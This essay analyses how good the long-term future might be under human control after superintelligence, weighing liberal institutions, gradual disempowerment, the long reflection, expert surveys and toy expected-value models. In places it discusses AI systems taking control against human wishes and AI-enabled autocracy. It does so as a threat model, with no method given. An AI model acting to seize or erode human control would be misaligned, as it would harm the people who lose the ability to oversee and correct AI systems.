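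It's less clear how much of the credit belongs to democracy. When Marx published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848, only about one in five men in England and Wales could vote, and no women could. Bismarck, who was no democrat, introduced national health insurance in Germany in 1883 to draw workers away from socialism. Fear of the crisis Marx predicted may have helped prevent it by prompting reforms like this one.

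The comparison also depends on people having other work to move into. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to do more complex work. There may be no such work if AI can do nearly all mental tasks better than people can.

Goldstein and Salib list four other upheavals that liberal societies have come through: electrification, the atomic age, the digital revolution and the information age. With the Industrial Revolution, that makes five successes out of five. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a probability from a run of results, puts the chance of a sixth success at (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86%. But the rule assumes that the sixth case is like the others, and in all five, states and companies still needed people. The record is good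 evidence that liberal societies adapt to new technology while they depend on their citizens, but much weaker evidence about what they would do without that dependence.

### What markets would still do

Goldstein and Salib make three arguments for markets. Prices reveal information that people can't easily put into words, because buyers show what something is worth to them by paying for it. Under ideal conditions, trade continues until nobody can gain without someone else losing, which economists call Pareto efficiency. Competition also rewards firms for inventing. Goldstein and Salib expect these benefits to last and some obstacles to shrink. AI could make contracts cheaper to write and enforce, and people who expected to live for millennia would have selfish reasons to care about the distant future.

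They aren't very worried that a few people will claim most of space first. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel had enormous early advantages, but neither dominates a world market now, because resources pass to whoever can use them best and rivals invent substitutes. But trade changes who uses a resource more reliably than it changes who is rich. When the American government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, shares in the successor companies rose and Rockefeller became richer.

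Efficiency is also a weak guarantee of a good outcome. Ord pointed out in a comment on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) that a world with one very happy person and eight billion miserable ones can be Pareto efficient. Markets can also reach the best distribution, but only if governments first transfer wealth, perhaps on a huge scale, and the result may then be due mostly to the transfers. Goldstein and Salib accept that governments would have to redistribute.

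A harder problem is that markets respond only to those who can pay. Suppose a company owns a million digital minds and could spare them great misery for $2 million. The minds have no money to offer, so the company keeps the $2 million. Goldstein and Salib rely on the Coase theorem, which implies that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient deal no matter who holds the rights at the start. But these minds can't bargain. Goldstein and Salib favour legal rights for AI systems that have their own goals. Those rights would let the systems own property and make contracts, but chickens and people who don't exist yet would still have no way to take part in markets.

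Welfare in these theorems means the satisfaction of preferences, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that people can have their preferences satisfied without gaining pleasure, friendship or art. If those goods are what matter, an economy could give people exactly what they want and still produce little value. Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, makes a different case for long-term liberalism, in which freedom is itself a central goal. If he is right, liberal institutions improve the future directly, as well as through what people do with their freedom.

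### Five arguments for democracy

Goldstein and Salib think the first argument for democracy, that it pools what voters know, will weaken. Under Condorcet's theorem, a large electorate has little advantage over a single voter when each voter is already reliable. If AI advice made each voter right 99% of the time, majority voting could improve accuracy by at most one percentage point, and it wouldn't improve accuracy at all if everyone consulted the same adviser. Policy might be better than it is now, but democracy would lose some of its advantage over a well-advised dictator.

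Their argument about public goods uses selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003. It assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone who has a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the leader needs. In a democracy, the selectorate is most adults and the coalition is just over half of them. A monarch may need just over half of a small nobility. In many autocracies, millions of people have a nominal say, but the leader needs the support of only a small circle of generals and officials.

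A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash, or with public goods, such as roads and research, that benefit everyone. In a country of a million people, a budget of $1 billion might buy public goods worth $3,000 to each resident. A leader who needs only 1,000 supporters can instead give each of them $1 million, and they will prefer the cash. A leader who needs 500,000 supporters can give each only $2,000, so public goods are the better offer. Public goods become the better offer once the leader needs more than about 333,000 supporters, even if the leader doesn't care about the public.

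The coalition's share of the selectorate also affects how much a leader must pay for loyalty, because supporters who help a challenger take power might have no place in the new coalition. If the coalition is 1,000 people out of a selectorate of a million, a defector's chance of a place is about one in a thousand, so the leader can buy loyalty cheaply and keep most of the money. Loyalty costs more when the coalition is half the selectorate, because a defector's chance is then about even.

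Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why markets and democracy would stop working in a larger civilisation. Some public goods would become cheaper per person. A discovery that costs $1 billion would cost $1,000 per person if a million people shared the bill, but only a tenth of a cent if a trillion did.

But the theory explains how leaders behave given the size of their coalition, and AI could change that size. Autocrats need generals and officials to command troops and run ministries. In a podcast about their paper, Goldstein and Salib discussed how loyal AI soldiers and bureaucrats could remove that need and make autocracy more competitive. Under the theory, leaders also have no reason to help anyone outside the selectorate, though they may do so by accident.

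Democracy can also make promises credible. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of democratisation, the poor majority can threaten the rich elite with revolt only at certain times. In an invented example, the poor can revolt one year in ten, and revolting would leave each of them $500 a year better off after counting the damage. The elite offers each of them $1,000 a year to stay peaceful. If it will pay only in the years when they can revolt, the offer averages $100 a year, and the poor do better by revolting. If the elite gives them the vote, they can keep the payments going in the other years too, and both sides avoid a revolution.

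As the forum essay on democracy's decline argued, this reason to share disappears if the elite can stop every revolt. Goldstein and Salib reply that technology might also give ordinary people more dangerous weapons, and that AI agents with their own goals might demand a share. Neither possibility is very reassuring. Cheap weapons of mass destruction would threaten everyone's survival and give governments a strong argument for constant surveillance. An elite that feared only AI agents would have a reason to share with them but not with other people.

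Goldstein and Salib think one argument for democracy, error correction, may grow stronger. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they couldn't have recognised the best policy in advance. This ability is worth more when nobody can foresee where a policy will lead, and when a dictator who lived for centuries could keep a bad one in place.

But voters correct only the errors they notice. Suppose every government gets two random, unrelated scores between 0 and 100, one for how well it serves voters and one for how well it serves everyone else. Voters keep replacing governments until one scores above 60 for serving them. On average, that government scores 80 for voters but still 50 for everyone else. If voters are 1% of those affected, elections raise the overall average only from 50 to 50.3. Elections would raise it further if voters cared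 about the others.

The remaining argument is that democracy helps people with conflicting values compromise. Elections and parliaments give each group some influence, and rights protect the losers. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more when AI systems, enhanced humans and digital copies of human brains have a wider range of goals, and when war could do more damage. This is a good reason to expect democracies to avoid ruinous conflict, but the value of a peaceful compromise depends on what the parties want.

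### Votes for copies, and rules that last

Letting AI systems vote would break elections as they now work. If a country with 200 million human voters gave every AI a vote, and creating an AI cost $10, anyone with a little over $2 billion could outvote the humans. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the law could deny the vote to AIs that only do what a particular person wants, cap the total share of AI votes, or limit how fast AIs reproduce. They also suggest requiring random variation in the political views of new AIs, so that creating more of them wouldn't reliably win votes for their creator.

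Capping AIs' share of the vote would be a serious problem if AIs matter morally. If AIs were 99% of the beings whose lives can go well or badly but had only 20% of the votes, a government could win elections while ignoring almost everyone it affected. But without a cap, humans could lose control. Goldstein and Salib think the right rule depends partly on whether AIs have wellbeing.

They also think constitutions would probably have to protect many of these rules from ordinary majorities. That conflicts somewhat with their case for error correction, because a mistake about whose interests count could then last a very long time.

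Goldstein and Salib are less worried about lock-in of the whole future. They respond to an argument in which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a dominant institution that has uncontested military and economic power and uses AI to preserve its values. Goldstein and Salib reply that no institution in history has met that description, and that elections, rights and separated powers help to prevent one. They conclude that the main question about lock-in is how such an institution could arise.

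Lock-in might not require a single ruler, though. If a thousand owners had permanent rights to different groups of galaxies, and each could defend its own against all the others, a thousand sets of values could last as long as a single ruler's. Owners could still trade, but nobody could make them reconsider their values. Goldstein and Salib want to settle space through private property, which could lead to something like this.

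### When governments no longer need people

Citizens might keep the vote and still lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. If AI can do this work better, companies and states that keep relying on people will lose ground to those that don't, so the dependence could disappear without anyone planning it.

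The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less say over the economy and the state. In the worse case of absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Either could end human control without any AI system seizing power.

Goldstein and Salib reply that voters don't want to starve and would demand redistribution. A government could give ordinary people whatever share of income it chose, and their spending would still shape what the economy produced, even if AIs produced most of it.

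Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated this reply. A government that lived on taxes from AI would have little reason to listen to its citizens, much like a rentier state that lives on oil revenue. It would also have power over citizens who depended on its payments.

Goldstein and Salib think this comparison to rentier states fails. It draws on the work of Hazem Beblawi, who defined rentier states as those living mainly on income from abroad. In the standard example, the state itself owns the oil. AI would earn much of its income at home, and if citizens owned it, the government would depend on their taxes. These owners could shut down production, as workers now do by striking. Even if a single company owned all the AI, voters could elect a leader who would tax or expropriate it. Goldstein and Salib also point to Norway, which has great oil wealth and a responsive government.

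A state can tax AI and still answer to its citizens. But AI owners have less leverage over a government than workers do, because it could seize a data centre and perhaps run it without the owner, but it can't confiscate a surgeon's skill. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people's work and taxes, so its example doesn't show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

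Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread the ownership of AI, which would make the government depend on many citizens. But if a few owners gain control of the government first, they can block redistribution, and ownership will stay concentrated. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI usage and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Goldstein and Salib prefer ordinary taxes and transfers to special taxes on AI.

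Some countries may have little AI of their own to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country like Britain whose AI belongs to American or Chinese owners, so the profits leave as licence fees. British voters can't expropriate a company in California. The country that receives the fees would earn much of its income abroad, which brings it closer to Beblawi's definition of a rentier state.

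In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib rely on people keeping the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also think people might keep the vote, but doubt it would achieve much once AI systems wrote and applied the laws and the government had nothing to fear from strikes or protests. The dispute is about whether elections alone can control a government or work only because the government also needs its people in other ways. This has never been tested directly, because every democracy so far has needed its people.

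### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill doubts that society can muddle through the arrival of superintelligence. He thinks it should aim for viatopia, an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future without anyone having decided what that future should be. Such a society might have great wealth, little risk of catastrophe, many options still open, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. Formally, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. One version is the long reflection, an earlier proposal by Ord and MacAskill in which humanity makes itself safe and then works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps.

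Goldstein and Salib call these proposals "faint-hearted" liberalism, because they sound liberal but could require illiberal measures. In their example, a small group with good values could seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely, with a 20% chance of achieving 50% of the physically possible maximum value. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly achieve 45%. If failure is worth nothing, the illiberal plan has an expected value of 10%, but it is the only option that could reach the 50% threshold. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option a supporter of viatopia would choose.

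MacAskill's definition seems to favor the liberal society, because it judges a society by its expected value, and a society that gambled on the seizure of power would be worth only 10%. He also compares societies with the best feasible future rather than the physical maximum. If the best feasible future achieved 80% of what is physically possible, the liberal society, at 45% of the physical maximum, would be worth 56% of the best feasible future and would already be a viatopia. His definition of an outcome includes a society's whole history, so it also allows for views on which a future that began with a seizure of power can't be near-best, however benevolent the dictator.

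The example depends heavily on what happens if the illiberal plan fails. If failure left the liberal society unharmed, the illiberal plan would be worth 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 45%, or 46%, slightly more than the liberal plan's 45%. It would be worth less than the liberal plan if failure left society with less than 43.75%, which seems likely after an attempt to end democracy.

The charge still has some force, because a vague goal leaves room for abuse. One commenter, David Mathers, noticed that MacAskill's essay doesn't discuss concentrated power or wealth. He also asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. Wei Dai objected that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better. If so, whoever designs the debates might also decide who wins them. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that MacAskill's other work includes many liberal proposals, such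 as guarding against AI-enabled coups and extending the rule of law to space.

They extend this criticism to the long reflection. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes about 370 times as large in 200 years, and society would change enormously in that time. They think a reflection that long would either have to hold back growth or be hard to distinguish from the debate that liberal societies are already having.

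*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that ordinary local choices keep adding up to practically irreversible changes. He thinks preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government, and people might get so used to a static world that they never ended it. The post replies that even this would be better than some alternatives, such as AI destroying humanity. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that a pause could make people worse at thinking. Without growth, people could gain only at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments to compete for resources. This second post recommends reflecting while the economy grows and people settle space.

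A narrower pause would avoid many of these problems. Ord's version lets ordinary life and progress continue, and delays only the steps that might be irreversible. Liberal countries have accepted limits like this before. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze territorial claims to a continent without holding back anyone's economy. Claims to distant galaxies could wait too, because a few centuries' delay would lose very little of what people could reach. But a single group that launched early could undermine the agreement, and preventing that for centuries might take a very powerful authority.

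The pause might not have to last for centuries, since, as MacAskill notes, superintelligence could do a vast amount of thinking in a short time. Goldstein and Salib reply that if an AI reached conclusions that most people rejected, society would have to either impose them, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue its case like anyone else. They suspect it might persuade few people.

### The best available and the near-best

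Goldstein and Salib argue that liberal institutions are better than the alternatives, not that they would produce a near-best future. They allow that liberalism may achieve only 10% of the value that is physically possible, and they would still favour it if nothing else achieved as much. Their arguments don't measure how much value any institution would secure. For example, selectorate theory can explain why an elected leader spends more on research than a dictator does, but not how much of a galaxy's potential either would waste. Someone could therefore accept their whole case and still agree with MacAskill that the expected quality of the future is around 10%.

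If liberal institutions would achieve 10% and the best alternative 5%, keeping them would gain five percentage points, while a reform that doubled what they achieve would gain ten. A committed liberal might therefore do more good by finding ways to represent those who can't vote or pay than by defending today's institutions.

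## Futures worse than ordinary, and the estimates people have given

Even if people stay in control, the future can be worse than ordinary, or even worse than extinction, because people can run tyrannies and factory farms. If extinction counts as zero, futures worse than extinction have negative value, so a small chance of one can cancel out a large chance of a pleasant future. An estimate of the future's expected quality therefore has to account for how bad things could get and how likely that is.

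### Reasons for hope and for worry

Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, set out the considerations on both sides. He co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank, and he found that most people working to prevent extinction had never asked whether humanity's expansion into space would be good. His list has six arguments that it would be, six that it would be bad, and eleven that could point either way. Most of the hopeful arguments have a gloomy counterpart:

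| Topic | Reason for hope | Reason for worry |
|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, disease and poverty have declined | People have a long record of harming one another and animals |
| Intentions | People increasingly get what they want, and mostly want good things | People also want power, status and revenge |
| Evolution | Selection can favour altruism | Selection spreads genes even when that makes animals miserable |
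| Power | Beings who can suffer may be able to protect themselves | They may be as powerless as farm animals |
| Dealings with others | Cooperation pays | Threats can pay too |

Future people might discover moral facts and act on them, which is a reason for optimism. However, many well-off people are unhappy, so wealth may not bring happiness. But rich, dissatisfied people can still have lives well worth living, so the future could be less good than we hoped without being bad.

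The row about power may matter most. A worker who hates a job can often leave, which limits how bad jobs can get. If most future minds can also leave or refuse to cooperate, widespread misery will be hard to sustain. Anthis thinks there will probably be many small, strange minds with no political power and nothing to bargain with. Their makers might be able to build them without the capacity to suffer, but that depends on whether suffering is useful for the work.

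Anthis also considers whether bad things are simpler to produce than good ones, because a good life needs many things to go right and one failure can spoil it. This seems a better reason to expect disappointing futures than terrible ones. If a future's value comes from multiplying several factors together, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, a zero on one factor makes the future worthless, but no worse than extinction. A future far worse than extinction would need something that keeps producing suffering.

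Anthis scores each argument by how strongly it supports a positive or negative value, then totals his own and other people's scores in several ways. About 40% of the totals are slightly negative, 30% are strongly negative and 30% are slightly positive. Hardly any are strongly positive.

These percentages describe how often a method of adding up the arguments gives a certain answer, so 30% doesn't mean a 30% chance of a terrible future. The choice of method can also change which side the total favours. Suppose three arguments for expansion score 3 each and one argument against it scores 8. Simple addition favours expansion by 9 to 8. If each extra point instead means ten times as much evidence, the total is 3,000 for expansion and 100 million against.

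Anthis concludes that the expected value of expansion is not highly positive, and he prioritizes improving the future over making it more populous. He advises being very skeptical of all such estimates.

### Harm that nobody wants

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that wonderful futures are more likely than terrible ones because people often do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. A rich civilisation would therefore probably spend some of its resources on making the best things it can, and almost nothing on making the worst. He allowed that the worst futures may be worse than the best are good, but thought them so much less likely that the expected value of the future is still positive.

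This is plausible for deliberate cruelty, but much of the suffering people cause now is a by-product of something else they want. Hardly anyone wants a chicken to suffer, but people want cheap meat, and crowding the birds makes it cheaper. According to Forethought, factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year, more than eight for every person alive. Over the same period, people became far richer and better educated.

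Anthis thinks this example supports more than one conclusion. The suffering is arguably unintentional, which suggests that people mostly mean well but that good intentions don't achieve very much. It is also arguably intentional, because people could end it and choose not to.

A toy model shows how much side effects could matter. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on the best things they can make, worth 1 per unit, and 0.01% on the worst, worth −1 per unit. Deliberate good then outweighs deliberate evil by a hundred to one, and the two together are worth 0.0099. The other 98.99% goes to ordinary purposes such as comfort, status and defence. If those uses are worth −0.01 per unit on average, they almost exactly cancel the 0.0099. If they are worth 0.05 per unit, they account for most of the value in the world. MacAskill's asymmetry therefore makes the future good on balance only if side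 effects are small or mostly positive.

Technology could remove some of these side effects. If producers can make meat more cheaply without animals, they will no longer have a reason to crowd chickens. Anthis thinks this may well happen, but he lists other activities, such as war games, scientific experiments, revenge and sadism, that better technology might not make harmless because they could use minds that suffer.

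Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz were more hopeful in *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* (2018). They expected future people to care at least somewhat about others and to have much more power to act on that concern. They also thought survival would let people decide against spreading through space if they later learned that it would do more harm than good, whereas extinction can't be reversed.

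Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a 2021 critique that their conclusion is not robust, because views that give extra weight to suffering, or fairly modest changes to the forecast, could reverse it. He also doubted that the choice to hold back is worth much, because the people making it would need the right values. Factory farming is some evidence for that doubt, since it has grown even though people have had the option of ending it for decades.

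### When competition decides

People might hold every public office and own every company, yet competition with rivals could still leave them little choice about what to do. Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage to whoever adopts them. States could agree not to adopt them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its rivals.

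Assadi finds it hard to see how people could choose their future if all three conditions fail. If he is right, the chance that competition decides the future is at least as high as the chance that all three fail. He gives no figure, but if there were a 40% chance of a world government, a 40% chance of strong agreements without one, and a 40% chance of strong defences without either, the chance that all three fail would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. To get it below 5% with equal probabilities, each would have to be above 63%. That may be too much to expect of agreements, because states that can't form a common government may also be unable to stick to treaties that demand a lot of them.

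Losing this choice could make the future terrible, but it wouldn't have to. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, but tended to displace them because farmland fed more people. Digital minds that copied themselves and competed for work might likewise evolve to focus better, and to enjoy their work more or be more afraid of doing it badly. In an extreme case Bostrom imagined, they would evolve to have no consciousness because it didn't help them do their jobs. A world of joyful workers could score well above zero, one of frightened workers far below it, and one of unconscious workers close to zero. Assadi leaves open how good or bad such futures would be on the whole.

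Assadi warns that societies may not always be as free to ignore competition as they seem to be today. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and more of it could make them more competitive. People now have far more than they need to survive, but if there is a limit to how much wealth anyone can get from a fixed stock of resources, a growing population could eventually bring everyone back to subsistence. That would undermine the hope that people will be altruistic because they are rich enough to afford it easily.

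A future like this is not under human control, even if people still hold office. An estimate that assumes only that people remain formally in charge therefore covers both futures where they have real control and futures where they don't. AI could help people keep real control, since a system that never ages could preserve the same goals indefinitely, but it would preserve mistaken goals just as well.

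### What the published estimates assume

MacAskill's estimates are conditional on survival, but they include futures that AI systems control. In *What We Owe the Future*, he thought the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, he raised this to nearly 10% after hearing arguments that people might agree on what is best or bargain their way to it. When he and Moorhouse analysed those arguments in more depth, he lowered it slightly, to 5–10%. The estimate rose at least fivefold without any new data about the future. Relying on arguments is reasonable when data is so scarce, but it suggests that another good argument could change the estimate just as much.

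One forum essay instead gives rough odds over seven grades of outcome. The highest, strong utopia, is a future that achieves at least 95% of its potential value, and the lowest is about as bad as physically possible. The grades in between include a universe full of lives like those of fairly happy people today, and one with little or no consciousness. The author considered four situations: people have a superintelligence that aims at what they would ideally want, people never build one, aliens take over with their own superintelligence, or a misaligned AI takes over. He expected by far the best outcomes from the first and by far the worst from the last. He guessed, with less confidence, that people without superintelligence would do better than the aliens.

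A commenter suspected that part of this was true by definition, because a superintelligence that aims at what people would ideally want is more or less a machine for producing good outcomes. Human control is a much weaker condition, because the people in charge might never ask a superintelligence what they would ideally want. High odds of utopia with such a superintelligence are therefore not an estimate of how well the future would go under human control.

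The author guessed that people who never build superintelligence would have a 50% chance of losing the universe to aliens, a 30% chance of losing it to an AI that aliens had built, and a 20% chance of keeping it. Most of this forecast is about what the aliens or their AI would do, so it doesn't describe human control either. He thought people would probably do fine if nobody conquered them, as long as dissenters could always leave and start again elsewhere. Without that freedom, he saw a large risk that they would get permanently stuck in a bad state. He called all of these numbers off-the-cuff.

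### What AI researchers expect

Thousands of AI researchers have given estimates for a related question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told them to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked how good or bad the overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. Each of the 2,704 people who answered divided 100% between five possibilities:

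| Long-run impact on humanity | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 75%, so we can't treat the medians as a single forecast. The mean for an extremely good impact is more than twice the median because a minority of researchers are very hopeful. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the same survey and reports that most researchers were unsure. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

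The answers also depend on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or disempower humanity just as permanently and severely, the mean answer was 16%, nearly twice the 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes, even though the survey listed extinction as an example of such an outcome. They mention a related study in which different wordings changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million.

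In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author reports that the median risk of extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result did not arise because people who worry about AI were more likely to take part. But it also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

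A bigger problem is that the survey asks what impact the machines would have on humanity, not how good the resulting world would be. A researcher could therefore ignore animals and digital minds when answering. An "extremely good" impact might also be worth very little compared with the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia would surely count as rapid growth in human flourishing, but on a linear view it scores almost zero.

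Other surveys have similar limits. Müller and Bostrom (2016) found in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that experts gave about a one in three chance that machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. In the 2023 survey, the mean probabilities for the same two categories totaled 27%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a more pessimistic group, three-quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but most of them were junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel that forecasts AI's impact on society by 2040, which is far too early for most of the outcomes this report considers.

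AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but was still preparing the results when it published the FAQ in October 2025. Researchers may have become more worried since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, and someone could want a slowdown whether they expected the future to be wonderful or terrible.

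### From a survey to an expected value

To turn the 2023 answers into an expected value, we have to supply what the survey leaves out. For this example, assume that all of the "extremely bad" answers refer to extinction or loss of control, and that people stay in control in every other case. Removing the 9% and dividing the other means by 0.91 gives a distribution conditional on survival and human control. Each category also needs a value on the scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. The values in this table are invented:

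| Impact | Probability | Assumed value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 25.3% | 0.50 | 0.126 |
| On balance good | 31.9% | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Neutral | 23.1% | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| On balance bad | 19.8% | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The contributions add up to an expected value of about 0.17, nearly three-quarters of it from the top row. Someone with a linear view might think all four assumed values are ten times too high, which would lower the expected value to 0.017. The researchers gave only the probabilities, which matter less here than the values we assumed.

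Adding a 1% chance of a future worth −10 removes well over half of the expected value. A future worth −10 is so bad that a 91% chance of a best feasible future would only just make up for a 9% chance of it. The other futures now share the remaining 99%, so the expected value falls from 0.17 to 0.99 × 0.17 − 0.01 × 10, or about 0.07. The median future is still "on balance good".

The effect depends as much on how bad the worst case is as on how likely it is:

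| Value of the worst case | 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| −10 | 0.16 | 0.07 | −0.34 |
| −100 | 0.07 | −0.83 | −4.84 |

If suffering and happiness are equally important and take the same resources to produce, the worst case might be about −1, and a small chance of it would hardly matter. Anthis weighs a unit of each equally, but he notes that when people compare the most intense pleasure and pain they can imagine, the pain tends to seem larger. Someone who would refuse ten days of the greatest pleasure if they also had to endure one day of the greatest pain might put the worst case at −10 or lower.

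A low estimate for typical futures makes bad ones more important. On the linear view with an average of 0.017, the same 1% chance of −10 lowers the expected value to about −0.08. People who think most pleasant futures are worth very little should be especially concerned about terrible ones, unless they think terrible futures are as far from the worst possible as pleasant ones are from the best.

### Compared with losing control

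A low score for human control might seem to imply that it hardly matters whether people keep it. But the value of keeping control is the difference between *H*, the expected quality of the future under human control, and *N*, its expected quality if AI systems take control against human wishes. Neither number is enough by itself, as these invented cases show:

| *H* | *N* | Value of keeping control |
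|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.07 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |

Keeping control is worth more in the second row than in the first, even though the future under human control is far worse. In the second row, losing control would destroy all of the future's expected value. In the first, people would create a very good future, but AI systems would create one almost as good without them. This could happen if nearly any intelligent mind would accept good moral arguments.

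Many arguments for a low *H* also support a lower *N*. If a near-best future is a narrow target that people would probably miss, an AI system with more or less arbitrary goals would probably miss it too. Suppose we start with *H* at 0.40 and *N* at 0.04, then learn that the target is so narrow that both should be ten times lower. The value of keeping control falls from 0.36 to 0.036, but the value of preventing extinction falls by the same factor, so keeping control is as important relative to preventing extinction as it was before.

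The last row is difficult because, with the survey's distribution, a 2% chance of a future worth −10 is enough to bring *H* down to −0.03. AI systems with no interest in anyone's experiences might fill space with machinery that feels nothing, which would be worth about zero. The forum essay with seven grades of outcome predicts something like this from misaligned AI. People care about minds, so they are more likely than such AI systems to create them, and some people might want to hurt those minds.

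But AI systems could also create minds that suffer, if such minds were useful to them or if the systems fought one another, so there is no good reason to set *N* at exactly zero. The 2% is also invented. Even if *H* were slightly lower than *N*, that would not make it acceptable for AI systems to kill or subjugate people, which is wrong on most moral views whatever its effect on the average. Halving the chance of the terrible future, from 2% to 1%, would also be a better remedy, since it would raise *H* by 0.10, more than three times the gain from handing the future to indifferent machines.
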